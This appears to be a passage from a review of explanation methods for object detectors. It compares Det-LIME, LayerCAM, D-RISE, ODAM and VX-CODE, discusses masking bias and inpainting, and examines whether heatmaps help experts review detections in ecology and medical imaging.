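A new box can match only if it has the right class and its IoU with the original exceeds a threshold. If its confidence is p, the matching score is

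match = min(p, 0.95) × (0.7 + 0.3 × IoU)

For a confidence of 0.98 and an IoU of 0.8, this gives 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.89. If the IoU drops to 0.5, the score is still 0.81, so it depends much more on confidence than on the position of the box. D-RISE multiplies by the IoU itself, so the same drop would reduce its score by more than a third. Zhou, Johnston and Bent chose the constants after pilot runs and capped the confidence to keep one very confident detection from dominating the total.

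Spatial focusing gives each pixel the value

heat = β × w × overlap × exp(−3d / r)

where β is the coefficient of the pixel's superpixel, w is the weight of the detection, and overlap is the share of the superpixel that lies inside the box. The last factor measures closeness: d is the distance from the pixel to the centre of the box, and r is the length of the box's diagonal. If an image has several detections, each pixel keeps the highest value that any of them gives it. (The printed formula also takes the maximum over all superpixels, which would produce the same smooth blob in every box. The published maps look different, so the software presumably uses the pixel's own superpixel.)

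This step removes much of LIME's information about the background. A superpixel outside every box gets zero, however large its coefficient. Suppose a seal at the centre of a square box has a coefficient of 0.2, and a patch of ice with a quarter of its area inside the box has a coefficient of 0.6. At the middle of the box's edge, the closeness factor is 0.35, so the ice gets 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.05, while the seal gets 0.2. The ice looks only a quarter as bright as the seal, although it affected the detector three times as much. In the experiment with the marker, Det-LIME would have set the marker to zero unless its superpixel extended into the box.

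The map also loses most negative evidence. A superpixel that lowers the total score has a negative value for the box it lies in but zero for a box elsewhere in the image, and the map keeps the zero. The raw coefficients from step 5 still contain both the background and the negative evidence, so a reviewer should look at those too. The optional filter in step 1 is also risky here, because both seals and the ice that this detector confuses with them are dark.

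Fitting one formula to the total score mixes the effects on different detections. Suppose a superpixel on the right-hand seal raises that seal's matching score by 0.8 and lowers the left-hand seal's by 0.2. With equal weights, its coefficient is (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.3, which isn't enough to recover the two separate effects. If two penguins' boxes overlap, both use the same coefficients in the shared area. Only the overlap and closeness factors distinguish the two penguins, much as cropping does with an Eigen-CAM map. Fitting a separate formula for each detection would solve this without extra detector runs.

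### Seals, penguins and black ice

Zhou, Johnston and Bent tried Det-LIME on a Faster R-CNN that finds harbour seals in drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska, and a YOLOv9 that finds penguins among albatrosses. They compared it with LayerCAM only by eye and did not measure run time. LayerCAM's maps were sometimes sharper and followed the visible parts of the animal more closely. For one seal, Det-LIME's map was brightest on the ice nearby. The paper suggests that the detector may have used that ice as context, but a coarse superpixel or a noisy coefficient could produce the same map. The study did not include a deletion test, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

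Faster R-CNN detected a patch of black ice as a seal. Det-LIME highlighted dark, high-contrast textures inside the bounding box, while LayerCAM's map spread well beyond it. Zhou, Johnston and Bent concluded that the detector had confused the texture of the ice with that of a seal. In the penguin photographs, they used Det-LIME to examine false detections of albatrosses and others near the edge of the frame or where rock met grass.

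An earlier study from the same group did score LayerCAM, which did slightly better than LIME. *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) used a Faster R-CNN with the same training settings and accuracy, also on 76 test images of seals. It adapted LIME in much the same way, and the LIME scores it reports are identical to Det-LIME's. The hit rate in the table is the pointing game score for 132 annotated boxes. The attribution ratio is the share of the map's medium and bright pixels that fell inside the box.

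| Method | Hit rate | Attribution ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 94.7% | 67.7% |
| HiResCAM | 69.7% | 58.6% |
| Adapted LIME | 92.4% | 48.8% |

LayerCAM hit only three more boxes than LIME, 125 against 122. But it did so without any step that pulls the heat towards the box, and its attribution ratio was clearly higher.

In *On Thin Ice*, LayerCAM and HiResCAM also responded strongly to the black ice, the same region to which LIME gave high importance. Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis*, describe the same agreement for a dark patch of ice. In their example of a real seal, the two activation maps picked out the lower body, where the rear flippers begin to curve, while LIME marked the superpixel that contained the animal. Comparing the activation maps led them to notice that the ice had a similar curve, which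 was a more detailed clue to this mistake than LIME gave.

It's unclear why LayerCAM's map of black ice was diffuse in one study and concentrated in another. The image or the layer may have differed. The studies also suggest different reasons for the detection, texture in one and shape in the other, and a heatmap can't show which is correct. Finding out would require a test that changes one property at a time, such as lightening the ice without changing its outline.

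### How much of Det-LIME's advantage is built in

Det-LIME's hit rates look far higher than those of the other versions of LIME, SLIME and DLIME. SLIME combines the results of several LIME runs, and DLIME replaces the random masks with a deterministic procedure.

| Animals | Method | Hit rate, all animals | Hit rate, matched animals | Attribution ratio, matched animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | LIME | 17.91% | 25.33% | 22.14% |
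| | SLIME | 14.93% | 22.67% | 36.32% |
| | DLIME | 31.34% | 52.00% | 37.26% |
| | Det-LIME | 92.42% | 96.00% | 52.34% |
| Penguins | LIME | 3.42% | 27.96% | 29.55% |
| | SLIME | 3.46% | 28.67% | 35.11% |
| | DLIME | 4.38% | 36.20% | 40.15% |
| | Det-LIME | 82.20% | 98.92% | 39.79% |

The figures for all animals are unfair to LIME, SLIME and DLIME, because these methods made one map per image, for the most confident detection, and the test scored that map against every animal in the photograph. The penguin test set has 2,720 penguins in 321 images, so one brightest pixel per image can hit at most about 12% of them, unless boxes overlap. For seals, the limit is about 57%. Det-LIME's scores also leave out 270 of the penguins, because the test counted only animals with a matching detection.

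The comparison on matched animals is fairer because it includes only the 75 seals and 279 penguins that the other methods explained. Plain LIME still put its brightest pixel on the seal only a quarter of the time. This is a weakness of LIME as Zhou, Johnston and Bent ran it, since the brightest superpixel usually showed ice, rock or water. On penguins, however, DLIME's attribution ratio was slightly higher than Det-LIME's.

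Det-LIME's hit rate is a poor test of its coefficients, because spatial focusing multiplies them by two factors that favour the middle of the predicted box. If every superpixel had the same coefficient, LIME would have learned nothing about the image, but the brightest pixel would still usually lie near the centre of a box, and the hit rate would be close to 100% for any accurate detector. The attribution ratio would also be high. For an image with one square box, the closeness factor alone would put about 90% of the medium and bright pixels inside it, or about 67% if the box were twice as long as it is wide. Det-LIME's actual ratios of 52% and 40% are lower than both figures.

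Running Det-LIME with shuffled coefficients would show how much the masking contributes. Zhou, Johnston and Bent did not test the steps separately. They list this as future work, along with deletion and insertion tests. Until someone runs such tests, the results support Det-LIME as a tidier display of LIME's output, but not as a more faithful explanation.

### Rankings that change with the random masks

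*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures how much LIME's ranking of superpixels varies when only the random masks change. It runs LIME several times and averages the rank correlation between every pair of runs. An average of 1 means that all runs ranked the superpixels in the same order.

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, using an image classifier and default settings. They measured agreement on the ten most important superpixels with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement. The average was 0.889, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs, so LIME's ranking was fairly stable on ordinary photographs.

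A stable ranking can also be wrong. SLIME is meant to make LIME more consistent, but its brightest pixel fell on the seal even less often than plain LIME's. Averaging more runs reduces the noise from random masks, but it can't correct an error that every run shares, such as one caused by a misleading fill colour.

### Masked images unlike any photograph

A convolutional network processes every part of an image, so it also responds to whatever fills the regions LIME hides. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50 classifier on them. As more patches turned black, the classifier increasingly assigned labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image black, most of its labels had little to do with the picture, and LIME hides about half of an image by default.

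Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight fill colours, and the most important regions agreed barely more across colours than randomly chosen regions would. Blacking out the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the classifier's label no faster than blacking out random ones. Training the classifier on images with half the patches missing reduced the bias, but LIME would then be explaining a different model.

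The problem was much smaller for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, because Jain and colleagues could leave patches out instead of painting over them. This doesn't work for convolutional detectors or for the original DETR, which has a convolutional backbone.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masking unimportant parts of a scan pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible. LIME would then show healthy tissue as evidence of a tumour, because hiding that tissue lowers the tumour score. The paper proposes a calibration method, MCal, to correct the shift in the classifier's outputs. Both studies concern classifiers, so the size of the effect on detectors is uncertain.

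Another remedy is inpainting, as in LIME-G, which fills the gaps with generated content. Lindl and colleagues tried LIME on a photograph of a sticking plaster with eight fill colours, including black and several kinds of average, and none made the plaster the most important superpixel. Their method, LILI, ranked the plaster first. It follows LIME's steps but fills hidden superpixels with LaMa, a fairly small inpainting network.

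Inpainting can fail by restoring the object. In one example, the mask covered three rose hips but left a thin rim of red pixels, and LaMa used the rim to paint the rose hips back in. LILI therefore extends each mask by a few pixels to remove the rim, but neighbouring masks then overlap and can affect each other's coefficients.

Lindl and colleagues scored the maps by cropping the image to the highlighted area and checking whether the classifier still recognised it. A small crop that is classified confidently gets a lower, better score. LILI averaged −1.82 with masks extended by three pixels, compared with −1.63 for LIME. LILI took about 12 seconds per image, compared with 4.4 for LIME, and its rankings were slightly less stable, with a Kendall's W of 0.852. Lindl and colleagues suggest that the rankings are less stable because LILI's filling of a superpixel depends on which others are hidden,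 whereas LIME always fills it with the same colour.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used inpainting on a YOLOv9 seal detector, but edited whole objects instead of many random superpixels. They replaced the seals with ice or water in the 44 test images where the detector's confidence had reached 0.40, and the detector then found nothing in 36 of the images (82%). The paper gives a mean confidence of 0.108 for the other eight, but that would be below the detection threshold, so it looks like an average over all 44 images with the lost detections counted as zero. If so, the surviving detections still had a mean confidence of about 0.59, which means that either the editing left part of a seal behind in those images or the detector responded strongly to something else.

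They also cut out the seals and pasted them into 15 new settings, from deserts to offices. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 images (6.4%), which is good evidence that it did not need the ice. Most of the failures were in beach, rocky and winter scenes, and on beaches it missed the seals in 32% of images. The cut-outs included a rim of about three pixels from the original background, so the test did not remove the context completely.

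In a test that replaced seals with boats, the generator produced a believable boat in only 20 of the 44 images. The detector labelled half of those boats as seals, a weakness that an activation map of a seal would not have predicted because it covers only what is in the photograph. In some cases, though, the detector gave opposite results for two boats that looked alike, so a single edited image is weak evidence.

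What replaces the removed pixels affects the result even when the target is the whole animal. *On Thin Ice* removed superpixels in and around a seal's box one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduced the confidence most. Filling them with a constant background colour eliminated the detection in 97% of cases, random noise in 80% and blur in 21%. Blurring leaves the seal's rough outline, so the detector apparently needs fairly little detail. Someone who tested only with blur might have concluded that the highlighted area hardly mattered.

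The main drawback of realistic editing is that it is slow. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used Stable Diffusion and cite a rate of 50,000 images in five days on an A100 GPU, or 8.6 seconds per image. At that rate, the 1,000 masked images for one LIME explanation would take 2.4 hours. They recommend the method for validating a model and investigating failures, not for routine use.

### Regions that matter only together

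LIME gives each superpixel one coefficient, so it can't show that two regions matter only in combination. Suppose two detectors give these scores to a photograph of a surfboard on the sea:

| Visible | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Surfboard and sea | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Surfboard | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Sea | 0 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

An unweighted LIME fit and Shapley values both give the surfboard 0.6 and the sea 0.3 for each detector. But the detectors would make different mistakes. Detector A needs the sea to confirm a surfboard, so it would miss many surfboards on the beach. Detector B counts the sea as evidence even without a surfboard, so it could report one on empty water.

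The interaction between the two regions is the score with both visible, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. It is 0.6 for detector A and 0 for detector B.

A poor linear fit can be a warning sign. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) argues that LIME's coefficients don't count as an explanation unless the linear formula predicts the model's output well. For the bicycle that a detector recognises only when all four of its parts are visible, the best unweighted linear formula accounts for 27% of the variation in the scores. The heatmap alone does not show this poor fit.

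Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto's method, VX-CODE, looks for combinations directly. It divides the image into a grid of patches. Starting from a blank image, it tries adding each patch in turn, keeps the one that makes the detector's output most similar to the original detection, and repeats with the remaining patches. The sea alone doesn't raise detector A's score, but once the surfboard is visible, adding the sea raises it from 0.3 to 0.9, so VX-CODE picks the sea next. Another version starts from the full image and removes patches.

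The method can also add patches in groups of two or three, which helps when no single patch has any effect. Even groups of three would fail at first on the four-part bicycle, but the removal version would find one of the parts immediately, because removing it drops the score to zero.

In one example, VX-CODE highlighted the surfboard and the sea around it, while the other methods focused on the surfboard. When a detector had labelled a dog as a bird, VX-CODE highlighted the sky as well as the dog. ODAM and Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ highlighted only the dog's body, and the D-RISE map was noisy. For the detector trained with markers, VX-CODE found both the object and the marker.

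The marker experiment also shows why the deletion score alone can mislead. For aeroplanes, D-RISE had a better deletion score than VX-CODE (0.014 against 0.034), because hiding the marker was enough to lose the detection. But its insertion score was much worse (0.680 against 0.891), because restoring the marker without the aeroplane did not bring the detection back.

VX-CODE also had the best overall scores on ordinary COCO photographs. With DETR, its insertion area was 0.904 and its deletion area 0.053, compared with 0.871 and 0.114 for Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ and 0.839 and 0.149 for D-RISE. Much of this advantage comes from VX-CODE choosing patches by adding or removing them and measuring the same similarity score used in the tests. It also chooses patches by adding them for the insertion test and by removing them for the deletion test, while the other methods have to use one map for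 both.

A separate measurement supports the claim about combinations more directly. For each method, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto took the five patches with the highest values and computed the average interaction between pairs of them. The average was 0.051 for VX-CODE, 0.031 for D-RISE and 0.020 for ODAM. They did not include LIME in these comparisons.

VX-CODE can also miss distant background context. If a box covers no more than a fifth of the image, the method considers only patches centred within about a seventh of the image's width or height from the box. It is also slow. Adding patches in pairs took 768 seconds per detection on an RTX A6000 GPU. Testing pairs only among the 30 most promising patches, and only until the method had chosen a tenth of all patches, cut this to 96 seconds with almost no loss in the scores.

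## What explanations of single detections add to expert review

An expert who reviews a detector's output can accept each box, reject it, or correct it by changing the label or moving the edges. Often the image, the box and the confidence score are enough to decide. For example, a biologist who sees a box around bare ice can reject it without a heatmap. Per-detection explanations are more useful when the expert is unsure after looking at the image, or when someone needs to find out whether the detector will repeat a mistake.

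Studies of how doctors and other users respond to heatmaps measure whether people like a map, whether they trust the system more after seeing it, and whether they make better decisions with it. Many of these studies used classifiers, so their results apply only indirectly to reviewing a detector's boxes.

### What a map adds to the box and the score

A map can suggest why a detector raised a false alarm. When a detector mistook black ice for a seal, researchers suspected from the heatmaps that the ice's texture and shape had caused the error. One map supports only a guess, but if twenty false alarms show the same pattern, a developer knows what kind of photograph to add to the training data. This mostly helps the people who maintain the detector, since a reviewer who can see that the box contains ice would reject the detection anyway.

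Correct detections can also hide a fault. If a detector relies on a marker beside each aeroplane, as in Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto's experiment, its box may still fit the aeroplane perfectly, and the reviewer will rightly accept it. Unless a map highlights the marker, the fault stays hidden until the detector fails on photographs without the marker.

A per-detection map can also separate two boxes of the same class. In *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2023) explained a detector that looks for nodules, or lumps, in thyroid ultrasound images. In one image, the detector drew two boxes, but only the left one contained a nodule. Of the seven methods they used to explain the detector's final output, only D-RISE produced a separate map for each box. The other six, which included LIME, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, explained why the detector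 had found nodules in the image, so their maps covered both places and would have been little help to a doctor deciding whether to reject the right-hand box.

This result depends more on the target score than on the method. D-RISE was the only one of the seven methods that matched individual boxes, but LIME could have done the same with a rule like SODEx's.

Grad-CAM++ took 0.8 seconds per image, D-RISE 319 and LIME 380. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend Grad-CAM++ by default and D-RISE when the doctor needs a separate explanation of each nodule. But a reviewer is likely to want help with an image that has two boxes, one of them doubtful, and Grad-CAM++ gives a single map for both. Grad-CAM++ also did poorly on faithfulness. When the detector received only the part of the image that the map highlighted, its confidence fell by an average of 46% with Grad-CAM++ and 2% with D-RISE. The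 test probably favours D-RISE, because its maps have fairly high values everywhere and so leave more of the image visible.

Neither kind of map helps with an object that the detector missed, unless the reviewer notices it and supplies a box for D-RISE. For these cases, the thyroid study used a density map, which counts how many of the detector's early region proposals cover each pixel. In the study's examples without a detection, the proposals clustered around the border of the image. A density map shows where the detector's first stage placed its proposals, but not why the detector missed a nodule.

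Missed objects can be the larger problem. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* describes 86 cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the tool. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, and in 52 of those 76 the tool had missed a fracture. A reviewer who checked only the tool's positive findings, with or without heatmaps, would not have caught those missed fractures.

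### How far activation maps disagree

Reviewers usually see the output of only one explanation method, and another might have explained the same detection differently. In *Analyzing explainability of YOLO-based breast cancer detection using heat map visualizations*, Ariyametkul and Paing applied seven activation methods to one YOLO11 detector trained to find benign and malignant masses in mammograms. They judged by eye that the maps from HiResCAM, LayerCAM and EigenGrad-CAM (a class-aware version of Eigen-CAM) were more effective than those from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM (another Grad-CAM variant) and Eigen-CAM.

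For the three better methods, they measured what share of the annotated mass was among the brightest pixels of the map.

| Method | Average | Lowest image | Highest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| EigenGrad-CAM | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| LayerCAM | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.76 |

The averages differ by only 0.06, while each method's results vary by about 0.6 or more from image to image, so a reviewer can't assume that a map is good because it came from the method with the best average. The paper's comparison of all seven methods lists HiResCAM's score on its best image (0.75), not its average, which makes the gap to Grad-CAM's score of 0.14 look much larger. All these scores measure location accuracy, not faithfulness.

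In *A Study on the Reliability of Visual XAI Methods for X-Ray Images*, Stodt, Madan and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM on a YOLOv5 detector for chest X-rays. Their example image has three annotated boxes for an enlarged aorta, probably drawn by different radiologists for the same finding. The detector matched one of them and also falsely reported an enlarged heart. The Grad-CAM map was strong at the correct detection and weak at the false one. The Eigen-CAM map did not highlight the aorta, so a doctor who saw only that map might have doubted the correct box.

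Stodt and colleagues take the weak Grad-CAM response as a sign that the second detection was wrong. The weak response may only reflect a lower confidence score, which the reviewer can already read beside the box. One image can't show whether false alarms generally have weaker maps, and scaling each detection's map separately would hide any difference in strength.

Experts may also disagree about which part of an image a map should highlight. Pe, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, asked four radiologists to mark the fracture in 27 X-ray images of vertebrae. The radiologists' agreement was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.025 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They could not adjust brightness or contrast, and the images showed only a small part of the spine, which may have made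 the task harder than it is in a hospital.

The study then compared the combined markings with activation maps for a classifier that labels an image as fractured or not. HiResCAM maps had an average IoU of 7.3% with the markings. The radiologists agreed so little with each other that this low overlap is weak evidence about the quality of the maps. The highest overlap, 8.3%, came from a second network that Pe and colleagues had trained to imitate the HiResCAM maps. Because this network only approximates the original explanation, its slightly higher overlap shows that agreement with experts can improve without any gain in faithfulness.

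### Liking a map

The most direct comparison of LIME and Grad-CAM among doctors concerns classifiers. Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, surveyed 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists. They showed the clinicians explanations of two models, one for pneumonia in chest X-rays and one for COVID-19 in CT scans. Nineteen preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME.

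Part of this preference may be due to the display. The LIME images covered the less important areas in grey, and some clinicians worried that the grey hid essential details. LIME doesn't require the grey, because software can draw the same coefficients as a transparent overlay. However, half of the participants said the Grad-CAM colours made the scan harder to read, and some mentioned the difficulty for colour-blind readers.

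The survey collected opinions and did not test diagnoses, so it can't show which method helps a doctor more. People can also prefer the less faithful map, as Draelos and Carin found.

Zhao and Chan asked 40 users to rank four maps of the same detection by how reasonably each explained how the detector had found the object. They collected ten rankings for each of 120 objects.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
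|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 53.8% | 1.6 |
| D-RISE | 35.1% | 2.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 7.3% | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.9% | 3.3 |

All 120 detections were correct, so users could rank a map highly for covering the object neatly. The ranking therefore does not show which map would help them recognise a false alarm. A neat map could hinder them if it made a false alarm look like a normal detection.

### Trusting the system

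After seeing the maps, 11 of the 26 clinicians in the chest-imaging survey reported more trust in AI diagnosis, 12 were unsure and three reported no change. Sixteen of the 26 had never used an AI imaging tool, so they were giving a first impression. More trust is an improvement only when the system is reliable, and Ihongbe and colleagues did not test whether the clinicians who gained trust could tell when the models were wrong.

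Radiologists in the interview study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted both a heatmap and a confidence level for each finding. One said the heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". Another wanted the system to explain how it reached its answer. A heatmap can't fully explain this because it only marks a location in the image.

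The thyroid study included a survey on trust that covered false alarms. Its 16 participants were three radiologists, six medical students, six AI scientists and a patient. They rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation helped them understand the detector's behaviour. D-RISE did best for both correct detections and false alarms, with the middle half of its ratings between 4 and 5.

However, the participants saw the correct answer next to the detector's output, so they already knew which boxes were wrong. A high rating for a false alarm can therefore mean that the map made the mistake understandable. A doctor in a clinic doesn't have the correct answer, so the same map might look like a good reason to believe the box.

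A better test is whether people trust an accurate detector more than a less accurate one. Zhao and Chan showed users ODAM maps from two versions of FCOS, with mean average precisions of 42.3% and 36.6%, for objects both had detected correctly. Users found the better detector's map more trustworthy in 38.2% of responses and the weaker detector's in 28.6%. The better detector was therefore favoured in 57% of the responses that expressed a preference, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The maps gave users some information about which detector was better, but not much about any single case.

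### Deciding better

Another of Zhao and Chan's tests showed the clearest benefit for a detector's users. Users saw a heatmap for a photograph of a crowd and drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. Each method had 150 trials, and a judge who didn't know which method had produced the heatmap decided whether each box was correct.

| Method | Correct person | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
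|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 94.0% | 4.6 |
| D-RISE | 60.7% | 2.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.8% | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.2% | 1.7 |

Users were also less confident with the maps that misled them. With Grad-CAM, they could rarely tell which person the explanation was for, because the map highlighted everyone.

But a reviewer normally sees the detector's box and doesn't have to guess it from the map. A plain bright spot at the centre of each box would probably also do well in this test, although it would explain nothing. The result shows that ODAM can tie a map to one person in a crowd, but not that users would make better decisions about whether to accept the box.

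*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists diagnosed lung CT images more accurately with Grad-CAM maps from a classifier. Three radiologists assessed 912 images, first without the maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to one, and reading time fell by about 25%.

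The order of the two readings could explain part of both improvements. The radiologists had already seen every image once, so they may have remembered some of them, noticed details they had missed or worked faster with practice. A fairer design would start half the readers with the maps, leave several weeks between sessions and include a second reading without maps.

The 912 images also appear to come from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. Images from the same patient resemble one another, so the study contains far less independent evidence than 912 images from different patients would. The paper's CoAtNet model misclassified seven of the 912 images in its test set. If the radiologists saw maps from a similarly accurate model, they had almost no wrong outputs to reject.

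To measure what a heatmap contributes, a study has to compare AI with a heatmap against AI without one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that did this with 35 neurosurgeons. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. The AI's answer added 5.2 percentage points and the heatmap added 0.8. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of an explanation, 31% got worse.

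The review covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In these studies, heatmaps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. The reviewers treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. By that standard, the lung CT study, with three radiologists, and the vertebral study, with four, are weak evidence regardless of how many images they include.

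*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) deliberately used a poor classifier. In the study, 40 radiographers and 54 students looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant received three of 21 examinations. For each image, they gave their own answer, then saw a Grad-CAM map and could change their answer. After the last image of an examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis with its confidence and could change their answer again.

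The AI was right in 12 of the 21 examinations. Nine showed an abnormality, so answering "normal" every time would have been just as accurate. The feedback improved participants' accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among the students, when the image showed an abnormality. Reviewers are most needed in these cases. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, which was reasonable given its performance.

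Rainey and colleagues had no group that looked at the images again without any feedback, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. Their design still has an advantage over a single accuracy figure, because it separates the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. A made-up example shows how much an overall figure can hide. Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes, of which 90 are correct:

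| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes accepted | 85 of 90 | 89 of 90 |
| Wrong boxes rejected | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Right decisions in total | 92 | 93 |

With the maps, the reviewer's overall accuracy rises by one point, but the reviewer also accepts six false alarms instead of three. The maps therefore make the review worse if its purpose is to catch the detector's mistakes.

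### How a map can make a wrong detection more persuasive

A heatmap can strengthen automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer's answer even when their own judgement is better. Suppose a doctor sees a box, a score of 0.9 and a bright spot in the middle of the box. All three come from the same network and the same image, so they can all be wrong for the same reason, but the doctor may feel that three pieces of evidence agree. Some clinicians in the chest-imaging survey warned that the maps introduced cognitive bias or drew attention away from the original scan.

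The effect is probably strongest with methods that keep the map inside or near the box. G-CAME's Gaussian mask and cropped Eigen-CAM maps produce a tidy bright area for a false alarm as readily as for a correct detection. Scaling each map separately adds to the problem.

How much a reviewer should learn from a map depends on how often correct and wrong detections produce that kind of map. Suppose 90% of a detector's boxes are correct, and the map peaks inside the box for 95% of the correct ones. The table shows how likely a box is to be correct once the reviewer has seen the map, for two explanation methods:

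| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boxes whose map peaks inside the box | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that the box is correct if the map peaks inside | 90.5% | 96.6% |
| Chance that the box is correct if the map peaks outside | 82% | 39% |

With method A, a map that looks right should barely raise the reviewer's confidence, since the detection already had a 90% chance of being correct. Method B is much more useful, especially when its map looks wrong. A reviewer can't tell the two methods apart by looking at a few convincing maps of correct detections. To compare them, someone has to collect maps of known false alarms and count how many look convincing.

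Some evidence from medical images suggests that the position of a heatmap can help predict errors. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* examined four algorithms that diagnose polyps in images of the bowel. All four were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, a study of breast ultrasound, radiologists received a similar rule, that the model's prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the edges of the tumour or was mostly blue, the colour for low values.

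Both studies concern the diagnosis of a polyp or tumour that a doctor can already see. When a detector raises a false alarm, there may be no object to compare the map with. The rule also depends on how the software makes the map. If the software crops the map to the box, the map can't highlight anything outside it, and if it stretches every map to full brightness, no map will be entirely blue. If a detector legitimately uses context, such as the road under a car, a strict version of the rule would flag correct detections.

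One way to reduce overreliance is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the box or the map, as Rainey and colleagues did with their classifier. This takes more time and does not stop reviewers from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but it makes such changes visible. For a detector, reviewers would first mark the objects in the image without help, which would also reveal some objects the detector missed.

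Pe and colleagues propose a system that gives the radiologist one map of the evidence for "fracture" and another for "no fracture", instead of a single recommendation with a supporting map, so that the radiologist has to weigh the two. They have not yet tested whether these maps improve diagnoses. A detector could similarly provide a map for each possible label, such as "seal" and "ice", but only if it has a score for each. Most detectors have no class for ice, so a map of the evidence for it would be meaningless.

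A team can also measure overreliance directly by mixing known false alarms into the normal review queue and showing the map for a random half of them. If reviewers reject 70% of the false alarms without maps and 40% with them, about 40 false alarms in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a smaller drop, from 70% to 60%, would take roughly 350 in each half, which is more than the total number of images in most of the reader studies above.
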